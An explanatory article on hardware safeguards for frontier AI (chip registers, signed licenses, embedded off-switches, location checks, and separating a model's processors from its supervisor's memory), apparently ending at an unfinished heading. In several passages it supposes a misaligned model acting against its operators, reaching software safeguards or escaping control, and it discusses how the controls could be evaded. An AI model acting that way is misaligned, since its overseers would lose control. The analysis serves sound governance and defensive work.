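# Architectural fail-safes for large AI systems: limiting which machines can run them and separating logic from memory

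## What the fail-safes are, and the hardware they act on

Architectural fail-safes are safeguards that engineers build into the chips, servers and cables on which large AI models run. They act on this hardware and should hold even when the model misbehaves. Most AI safeguards instead act on the model's behavior, with developers training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs.

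One idea in the proposals is to limit which machines can run large AI systems. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need large numbers of specialized chips that very few companies can make. Governments could therefore control who buys these chips, and manufacturers could add circuits that stop a chip from working without permission. The other idea is to separate the parts of an AI system so that an operator can disconnect the processors, the stored knowledge or the controls from the rest.

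The people who propose these fail-safes worry about several failures. A model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a program that uses them. Someone could steal a model by copying its weights. Someone could also misuse a model without stealing it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples, and add military use by states. Or a company or government could train a model that a law or treaty forbids. Limits on machines address theft and forbidden training fairly directly, because a thief still needs chips to run a stolen model and a forbidden training run needs a great many.

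A model that acts against its own operators is a harder case. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that export controls and chip licensing guard against unauthorized people and give no protection once an authorized user starts a model whose aims differ from the user's. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files, needs wide permissions to be useful, and those permissions may let it reach any safeguard that runs in the same software. Putting the safeguard in circuits that no program can address is meant to prevent this. Ma and Forzani assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter those circuits. That is a large assumption where people have physical access to the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers among the open problems.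 Separation addresses the same danger differently: if no wire runs from the model's processors to its supervisor's memory, the model cannot overwrite that memory.

### One request through an AI server

When someone pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the request first reaches ordinary processors (CPUs). They queue it and pass it to an accelerator, a chip that specializes in the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Mickens, Radway and Netravali note in *Guillotine* (2025) that the CPUs also manage the model's access to databases and other devices, which makes them a natural place for controls.

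The weights are already in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the accelerator's logic, in the same package, with a very wide connection between the two. In hardware, logic means the circuits that calculate, and memory means the circuits that store data. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, count eight such stacks on each GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin generations.

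Inference, the use of trained weights to produce output, has two stages. Before the first stage, called prefill, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prefill, the accelerator's logic circuits process all the tokens in parallel in one pass. This produces the first token of the answer and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the accelerator generate each later token without reprocessing the whole prompt.

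Decode produces the rest of the summary one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before. For every token, the accelerator must load the model's weights and the active cache from HBM, as *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains. (Many recent models divide some of their weights into blocks, or "experts", and use only some of these at each step.) Each step requires little calculation, so the logic is idle much of the time while data loads from memory. The imbalance between logic and memory has grown. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

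A frontier model is too big for one accelerator. Software spreads the weights over several chips, which exchange partial results over the interconnect, the fast links that let many chips work as one machine. Before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on a single chip. The number of chips a frontier model needs today depends mainly on the memory its weights and cache take up. Some operators also run prefill and decode on different servers, an arrangement called disaggregated inference. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on a design for a personal AI computer, describes this arrangement as common in large data centers.

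Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed during inference. In each training step, the chips process whole sequences of text in parallel, much as in prefill, and then adjust the weights. They repeat this for weeks. Training moves large volumes of data between chips, so the interconnect's capacity matters most, whereas decode sends small messages very often and is more sensitive to delay.

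They also differ in scale. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a frontier developer training on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Serving a popular model to the public also takes thousands of chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), but a single copy of the finished model runs on far fewer. A control that detects large training runs may therefore miss a stolen model running in a small server room.

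The proposals also refer to firmware and attestation. Firmware is the low-level program that starts a chip or device and controls its settings, and the manufacturer can update it long after the sale. Attestation is a machine's cryptographic proof of its hardware and the software it is running. A regulator or a model's owner can use it to check a distant server before that server receives any weights.

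### Three meanings of "separating logic from memory"

The phrase covers three quite different plans. They are easiest to tell apart by what still works after the cut.

The hardware plan is to put processors and storage in separate units. Most computers already do this in a weak form. The World Economic Forum (2026), in an article on AI hardware, notes that the long-established von Neumann design keeps memory and processing physically apart, so the processor must fetch data for even a simple operation. This separation alone protects nothing, because the connection is always open. A fail-safe needs a connection that an operator can break. Breaking it stops the model's output, because decoding cannot continue without the weights.

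Separating logic from memory makes a system slower, and chip designers are moving the two closer together. Ma and Patterson recommend placing logic close to memory, or stacking the two, because a shorter path gives more bandwidth for less power. Disaggregated inference, which is sometimes confused with this fail-safe, puts prefill and decode on different servers, but each server has its own processors and memory, and each needs the weights.

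Inside a model, logic means the ability to reason, and memory means the facts the model draws on. Ordinary training mixes the two in the same weights. Some designers would keep the facts in an external knowledge store, which can be a database or a detachable block of parameters. Retrieval-augmented generation is a mild version of this, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. But retrieval doesn't remove any facts from the weights, so a model disconnected from the database still retains whatever it learned in training. Real separation would require keeping the dangerous facts out of the weights in the first place. An operator could then disconnect the store, and the model could still reason, but without the facts in it.

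For agents, separating logic from memory concerns where to store the notes, user histories and settings that last from one session to the next. *What happens if AI models are forced to be stateless*, a forum post, proposes separating this memory from the model under the name Artificially Distributed System Intelligence. It objects to the authority a company has when it both generates the answers and controls the user's long-term context. The post is one writer's sketch, useful mainly as an example of the idea. An agent that lost these records would keep all its abilities and most of its knowledge, but it would not know what it had done in earlier sessions. That might hinder a plan that runs over many sessions, but it would do little to prevent harm within a single session.

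### Fail-safe and fail-secure

When the power goes out, a fail-safe electric door lock unlocks, while a fail-secure one stays locked. The door hardware guide *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (iDigHardware, 2022) explains that fail-secure hardware is much more common where a lock controls entry and people inside can still get out freely. A fail-safe lock on an exterior door would let people into the building during every power cut.

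Official definitions for computer systems make the same distinction. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a way of shutting down that prevents damage to data, property and life, though it may still allow a security compromise. In NIST's definition, a *fail secure* system keeps its secure state but may suffer damage. Software designers do not always follow these definitions. *Countermind* (2025), a security design for language models, treats "fail-safe" as a synonym for "fail-closed". If its security engine crashes, the system rejects all requests, which a locksmith would call fail-secure.

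An AI safeguard usually needs both behaviors, and a full shutdown often provides both, since a model that isn't running can't answer a criminal or act on its own. But a server that switched off its processors and left its storage unlocked would be safe from a runaway model and still open to theft. It therefore makes sense to define an AI fail-safe as a safeguard that puts the system in its least dangerous state when something breaks, and to decide what that state is for each threat.

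*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes a strict rule for fail-safe systems, which must withdraw the permit to operate when the protection state is uncertain or invalid. Fault tolerance instead uses spare or varied components to keep a protective function available after one of them fails. A chip that followed the collider rule would halt whenever permission was missing or in doubt. Mickens and colleagues apply the rule to a whole AI server. The processors that supervise the model exchange regular signals, or heartbeats, with a control console, and if either side misses one, the system powers down and disconnects its cables.

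Stopping the model can itself be dangerous where a hospital or power grid depends on it. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious actors, or even a misaligned AI system, could turn a remote disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or endangering people. *Countermind* includes an intermediate state for when a less critical component fails, in which the system might permit only low-risk operations such as reading. That is sensible for an office assistant, but if a model may be trying to get around its controls, partial service leaves open a channel it could exploit, so a full stop looks like the better default.

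### From export limits to locks on the chip

The idea of limiting machines entered policy through trade law. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most AI-relevant chips to Chinese organizations. In October 2023 it updated the rules and requested public comment on technical ways to stop large numbers of controlled chips from working together to train powerful models. The same month, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations; a later order revoked it in January 2025. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues surveyed controls that might be built into the chips. They described limits on the links between chips, and a signed digital license, held on the chip and renewed periodically, without which the chip would stop or slow down. They also considered requiring several parties to approve a large training run, much as some nuclear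 weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They called such enforcement highly speculative and its robustness unproven. An August 2024 workshop, which led to the report by O'Gara and colleagues, examined licensing further, along with ways for a chip to verify its location and which other chips it is connected to. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Several that an international treaty would need most, including on-chip counting of operations and enforcement built into hardware, ranked as the least mature.

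Ansari also found that policy writers seldom engage with the engineering and that hardware-security engineers rarely write about governance. That may help explain why work on limiting which machines can run AI systems and work on separating the systems' parts have mostly developed independently. The design by Mickens and colleagues comes closest to combining them. It would have the law require potentially dangerous models to run only on approved machines, and a control terminal would use attestation to check a machine before loading the model. Inside the machine, the model and its supervisor have separate processors and separate memory, and the model's processors have no physical connection to the supervisor's memory. This separates the model from its controls but leaves the model's own logic and memory together. The design deals with models only after training, so it does not address forbidden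 training runs. It is a proposal in a workshop paper, with no prototype or measurements.

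## How many machines can run a frontier model

Limiting which machines can run a model can work only if capable machines are scarce. Machines that can train a frontier model or serve it to many users are scarce, but some ordinary servers have enough memory to run a single copy of a trained model.

### Memory and speed for a single copy

Two formulas give the requirements for one copy of a model. Parameters are the individual numbers in the model's weights, and each takes up a certain number of bytes.

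memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

highest speed for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Working memory is mainly the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. Each user needs a separate cache. Active weights are those the model uses for a given token, but the machine has to hold all the weights because the next token may need different experts.

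Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its developer has published its size. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights take up 525 GB, and the machine reads 26 GB of them for each token.

Take a server with 768 GB of ordinary memory, the kind that serves a CPU, and a memory bandwidth of 500 GB per second. The weights fit, with 243 GB to spare for the cache. Dividing 500 by 26 gives a ceiling of about 19 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. In practice the server would be slower, since it must also read the cache for every token. Its CPUs also calculate far more slowly than AI chips, so a long prompt could mean a long wait before the first word appears. (Software can beat the formula by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass.)

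An AI server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 GB of memory, somewhat less than the ordinary server. But each H100 has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's specification, or 26.8 for all eight. That is more than fifty times the ordinary server's bandwidth, and it raises the maximum speed to about 1,030 tokens per second. The real speed is again lower, because the chips have to exchange partial results and rarely read equal shares of the weights. The AI server can also read a set of weights once and use it for many users' tokens, so most of its advantage comes from serving many people at once, and the ordinary server may be enough for a single user who is willing to wait.

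Compression changes these figures a good deal. Developers often store weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory they need to a quarter or a half. The *Mistral Large 3* guide, from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports that the 4-bit version of Mistral's previous large model performed about as well as the 8-bit one, but did worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images. A companion page, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, lists eight Nvidia H200 chips for the 8-bit version and four of the newer B200s for the 4-bit one.

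Other open models are larger. The investor Tunguz puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion. The table shows how many 80 GB H100s would be needed to hold these models' weights, based on the memory formula without working memory.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H100s to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 4 | 338 GB | 5 |
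| Mistral Large 4 (1.05 trillion) | 4 | 525 GB | 7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 (2.4 trillion) | 4 | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

### Serving the public, and training

Public services need far more hardware. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), gives a median estimate that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million). One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. Reported figures suggest that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, for around a billion users. Half of the year-end total is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,150 users.

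The best available figure for training is a rough estimate by William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. He told the magazine Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He gave no method, so only the order of magnitude is worth relying on. Even at the low end of his estimate, the same work would take eight such chips about 4,000 years. Training, unlike inference, therefore couldn't be done slowly on a few machines.

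Less capable models take fewer chips. According to Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral trained that model on 3,000 H200s, and the finished 8-bit version runs on eight. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that the company says it trained that model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. He also notes that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of it in software development. A rule that covered only clusters of 100,000 chips would therefore restrict the leading companies but still allow others to train models like Large 4.

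The number of fast chips in one network and the links between them limit training. Mass service depends on the total supply of chips, which can be spread over many sites. A single copy needs only enough memory to hold the model, and bandwidth determines how fast it runs. Scarce hardware might let governments restrict training, and perhaps mass service, but it does little to stop a malicious user from running one copy.

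### Open weights

For a closed model, that weakness matters only if someone steals or leaks the weights. Anyone with enough storage and memory can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many capability tests. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a lag of three months. The lag is longer in some fields that matter for safety. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

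If these lags persist, a capability now found only on a few companies' servers will be available for download in about half a year. After that, the number of machines that can run it will be roughly the number with enough memory. A limit on training could prevent this only if it took effect before anyone trained the dangerous model and also covered open developers.

### The supply of chips

Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total had tripled in a year, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026.

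At eight H100s per copy, 16 million could run about two million copies of Mistral Large 4. This figure is rough because the unit compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic and ignores memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. It also leaves out ordinary servers, since Epoch counts only specialized AI chips. The same 16 million would form 160 groups of 100,000, but very few owners could assemble one. Epoch calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

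Production is even more concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain in their treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Fithian adds that a single German company makes the mirrors for those machines.

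A few governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips, or require manufacturers to record where each one goes. Nvidia has more competition than TSMC or ASML. In the last quarter of 2025, it shipped about 65.5% of the computing power counted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped about a fifth, and China's Huawei around 3%.

China is the most likely place for an independent supply chain to develop. Fithian says it has come closest to having one but still needs components from abroad, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Other estimates support this comparison. Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*, estimates that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is below the low end of Epoch's range for OpenAI. This could change during a long agreement, particularly if China saw the agreement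 as a way to keep it behind.

### Registering and concentrating chips

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. They set limits on training and on unregistered hardware:

- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, training would need approval from inspectors representing both countries, who would be present at the site.
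- Further training of models that already exist would be illegal above 10²³ operations.
- Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit of 10²⁴. If Fithian's 100,000 chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half their peak speed, they would perform about 10²⁷ operations in four months of training, a thousand times the limit.

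The hardware limit follows from the training limit by a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

An H100 can perform almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore train a small model but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register any chips.

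Someone might try to avoid registration by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Ten linked groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about ten weeks, if the links were fast enough. The proposal therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or they work on the same task over a network. The separate limit on memory is also meant to prevent people from avoiding registration this way.

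Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move AI chips, and even broken chips would count until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners. Small clusters might have to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Concentrating the chips makes them easier to inspect and would let other countries disable them more quickly if a government broke the agreement.

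Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site because they don't think current chips are secure enough for remote supervision. They expect it to take another two to five years to develop mechanisms in the chips that could resist a capable state. Until then, they point out, an owner could defeat some remote checks by declining to update a chip's firmware.

Finding the clusters is the difficult part. Scher and colleagues think the size and power consumption of sites with 100,000 chips make them hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At their own threshold of 16 chips, governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers. Fithian is more optimistic about records. He says businesses that buy millions of dollars' worth of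 computers report them to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. But that incentive would hardly affect a government running a secret project.

Even a register that missed only 1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave 200,000 unaccounted for. Gathered in one place, these chips would be enough for a very large training run, but they would probably be visible. If they were scattered in groups of fewer than 100, they would be much harder to find and to use for training one model, but they could still run about 25,000 copies of a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

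The treaty would allow most of the copies in the table above. At 4 or 8 bits, Mistral Large 4 fits within 1,280 GB and on fewer than 16 H100s. Kimi K3 at 4 bits is slightly too large, but an ordinary server with enough memory could hold it and seems to fall outside the definition, which counts only accelerator memory. The treaty's permissiveness is largely deliberate, because Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public and want existing AI services to continue. They acknowledge that if a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone already existed, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

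In Chapter 8 of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for caps that would cover inference from the start. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, but argues that chips are easier to manage because manufacturers can build controls into them. His caps would restrict how many chips can connect to one another, how much training or inference a user may do before needing new permission, and how fast a model may run. These limits could keep an approved service from growing without its regulator's knowledge. But they depend on chips that have the controls, so a model running at 19 tokens per second on ordinary CPUs would escape them.

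### Why thresholds age

A fixed threshold becomes less strict as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² after three years. To keep the same control over what people can train, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to register individual chips, and they may already struggle to find groups of 100.

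Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same research. A regulator could prepare for steady improvement by lowering the threshold on a schedule, but might learn of a jump only after someone had used it. The proposal lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The change then lapses unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

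Efficiency affects inference as well, though the published figures concern training. If a smaller model can do what a larger one once did, it needs less memory and reads fewer bytes per token, so more machines can run it. But the leading open models have been getting larger. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as Mistral Large 3. The newest model may need more hardware each year even as the hardware needed to match last year's capabilities falls. A threshold based on the size of today's best model would not account for that fall.

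Scher and colleagues conclude that limits on chips cannot last without limits on research. Their agreement would prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general AI, and training runs that need approval could use only techniques from an official list. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because more efficient methods would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate may be right, but inspectors can count chips and measure a building's power consumption, and they have no comparable way to detect an idea. The longer an agreement lasted, the more it would depend on the research ban, which is harder to verify.

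## Chips that stop working without permission

A chip license would limit the use of even those chips that inspectors never find. Each chip would stop or slow down when its signed permission expired, so a smuggler who hid one would still need a regulator's signature every few days or weeks to keep it running at full speed.

### Offline licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a manufacturer could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie calls this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. The license is a small file that the owner can carry to the chip on a storage device.

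The scheme depends on digital signatures. The regulator keeps a private key, a secret number with which it signs each license. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. A license then passes through five steps:

1. The owner reads the chip's identification number and sends it to the regulator, by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for.
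2. If the regulator approves, it fills in the chip's number, a serial number for the license and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs the file.
3. The chip checks the file. The chip number must match, the serial number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be plausible, and the signature must fit the public key.
4. The chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
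5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it shows an error message and does no more calculations.

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits, so the meter in effect measures running time. Petrie chose this measure because every AI chip can count cycles and running time is simple to regulate. The cycle count doesn't show what the chip is doing. His example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week.

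The regulator cannot cancel a license that is already in the chip. It can only decline to issue the next one, and an owner who has saved several licenses can keep running the chip for longer. Petrie suggests that before issuing new licenses, regulators demand proof, by attestation, that the owner has used the old ones. Even so, the delay makes offline licensing much better suited to countering theft and smuggling, or enforcing a planned halt to training, than to responding to an emergency. If a model escaped its operators' control on the first day of a week-long license, the license would not stop it during the other six days.

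### What the firmware design needs

Petrie's design requires three hardware features, which many chips already have for ordinary security reasons:

- **Firmware verification.** The chip starts only if the manufacturer has signed its firmware. Without this check, an owner could install a version that ignores licenses.
- **Rollback protection.** A counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip may run. Otherwise an owner could reinstall a genuine version from before licensing began.
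- **Secure non-volatile memory.** This keeps its contents when the power is off, and an owner cannot easily rewrite it. It holds the chip's identity and the record of used licenses.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the chip has all three. The brief does not specify how much of the secure memory is free, which could be a constraint. The safest place to record a used license is in fuses, tiny elements that a chip can change only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each license lasted a week and used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years. To cover five years, each license would have to last about 18 days, and the regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

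He offers an alternative that needs no record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, and the regulator signs a permission for that number only. This prevents reuse of old permissions, but every restart requires an exchange with the regulator.

The design is weaker against physical attacks than against software attacks. Someone with the right equipment might interfere with the meter, the stored records or the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie argues that this would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles are a good defense against anyone trying to fill a data center with smuggled hardware, but a weaker one against a thief who needs only eight chips to run a stolen model.

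Firmware also has bugs. If the manufacturer signs a version with a security flaw, every chip remains open to attack for as long as its owner does not update past that version. Licensing also inconveniences honest owners, because a chip that loses power loses whatever was left of its current license.

Licensed hardware has some commercial precedents. Under a program called Intel On Demand, buyers of certain Xeon server processors can pay to activate extra features later, and the processor checks a signed file from Intel before it turns them on. The processor works without the license, so a customer who cheated would gain only the extra features. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build than this restriction, because the chip would not have to recognize what kind of work it was doing. But both companies were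 protecting revenue or market segments, while a chip license for frontier AI might have to withstand attacks by an intelligence agency.

Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia opposes such mechanisms, and wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

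### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An attacker who gets past a firmware lock once controls the whole chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the lock over thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, placed among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block would perform a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right, and would stop performing it without current permission. The chip would then produce wrong results or none.

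Each block works independently. It generates a random number, which the chip sends to the licensing authority, usually through the owner. The authority signs a license for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and raises its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on and falls by one with every operation. Petrie compares this to a deadman's switch, which cuts out unless someone keeps holding it. He chose this design because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and without an internet connection.

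The blocks take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which other engineers have built with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is fewer than 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block.

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

This leaves out the logic that collects the blocks' requests and distributes the licenses, though Petrie suggests a small controller already on the chip could do both.

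With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses a day for each block, the authority would sign 20 billion licenses a day, or about 230,000 per second. Over five years, it would sign about 36 trillion. Petrie uses this total to show that 128-bit random numbers are long enough, since the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. At this volume, officials could not review individual licenses. They would decide which chips belong on an approved list, and a computer with access to the signing key would sign the licenses around the clock.

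In most computer security, the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The argument works if the blocks fail independently, but ten thousand copies of one circuit share any flaw in its design, and a stolen signing key would unlock them all.

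Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block. Some would use other forms of cryptography, including forms that should resist quantum computers, and some would use none. Each block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and a valid license must contain 50 that the block picks at random. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, an eavesdropper might have seen half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50, which leaves 2²⁵, or 34 million, possibilities. If the block took one second per attempt, trying them all would take about a year per block.

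Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a government that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal. Someone would also have to check that the factory built the blocks as designed, which Petrie would do by taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. A country that makes its own chips could leave the blocks out.

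This design exists only on paper, and its sizes are taken from published circuits. Only a test chip could show how thousands of blocks affect speed and manufacturing yield, or how often a faulty block would stop a chip whose owner has permission. In an earlier paper, Petrie estimated that licensing in hardware was two to four years away.

### Rules that can change after the sale

Both of Petrie's designs enforce a single rule, that a chip without a license does not run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would enforce more detailed rules. A secure processor next to the accelerator would check whether the accelerator's work complies with a policy, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The policy is software, so several parties, such as governments that have signed a treaty, could change it together without replacing the chips.

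In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes using mechanisms like this to make open-weight models safer to distribute. The hardware could keep a verifiable log of training runs or cap the computing power available to jobs without attestation. Gomes hopes this would discourage people from retraining open models to remove their safeguards. But he also cites an experiment in which retraining on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, weakened a model's safeguards. No practical cap on computing power would prevent a job that small. A log might record it if the chip had the mechanism, but someone would still have to read the log.

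Updates would let the parties lower a training limit each year as methods improve, but they would have to trust a much more complicated device. A processor that interprets policies can go wrong in many more ways than a counter that stops at zero, and every update could introduce a fault or a hidden exception. The enclosure is also hard to engineer, because it has to keep attackers out while letting in power, cooling and fast data cables.

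FlexHEG, like the embedded off-switch, is still a proposal. Gomes lists older hardware, large-scale attestation and the protection of civil liberties as unresolved issues. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining offline licensing with chip registers and production limits to create a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. They concede that some of the mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

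### Location as a condition of use

A regulator that issues licenses could first ask a chip to prove where it is. The leading method, which El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes, measures how long a digital signal takes to travel between the chip and several reference servers and back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

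In optical fiber, signals travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could not make that round trip in 10 milliseconds, so the reply proves that the chip is not on the mainland.

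A slow reply proves much less, because a reply after 25 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. A regulator would therefore need reference servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be. With several servers, the chip must be within range of all of them, which narrows down its location.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The obvious way to cheat is to have another device answer from a permitted country. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its reply with a key that never leaves it, so the check depends on how well that key is protected.

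Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet, and those processors would pass every location check. The US Commerce Department introduced a rule against some of this remote access in November 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### What Nvidia has shipped

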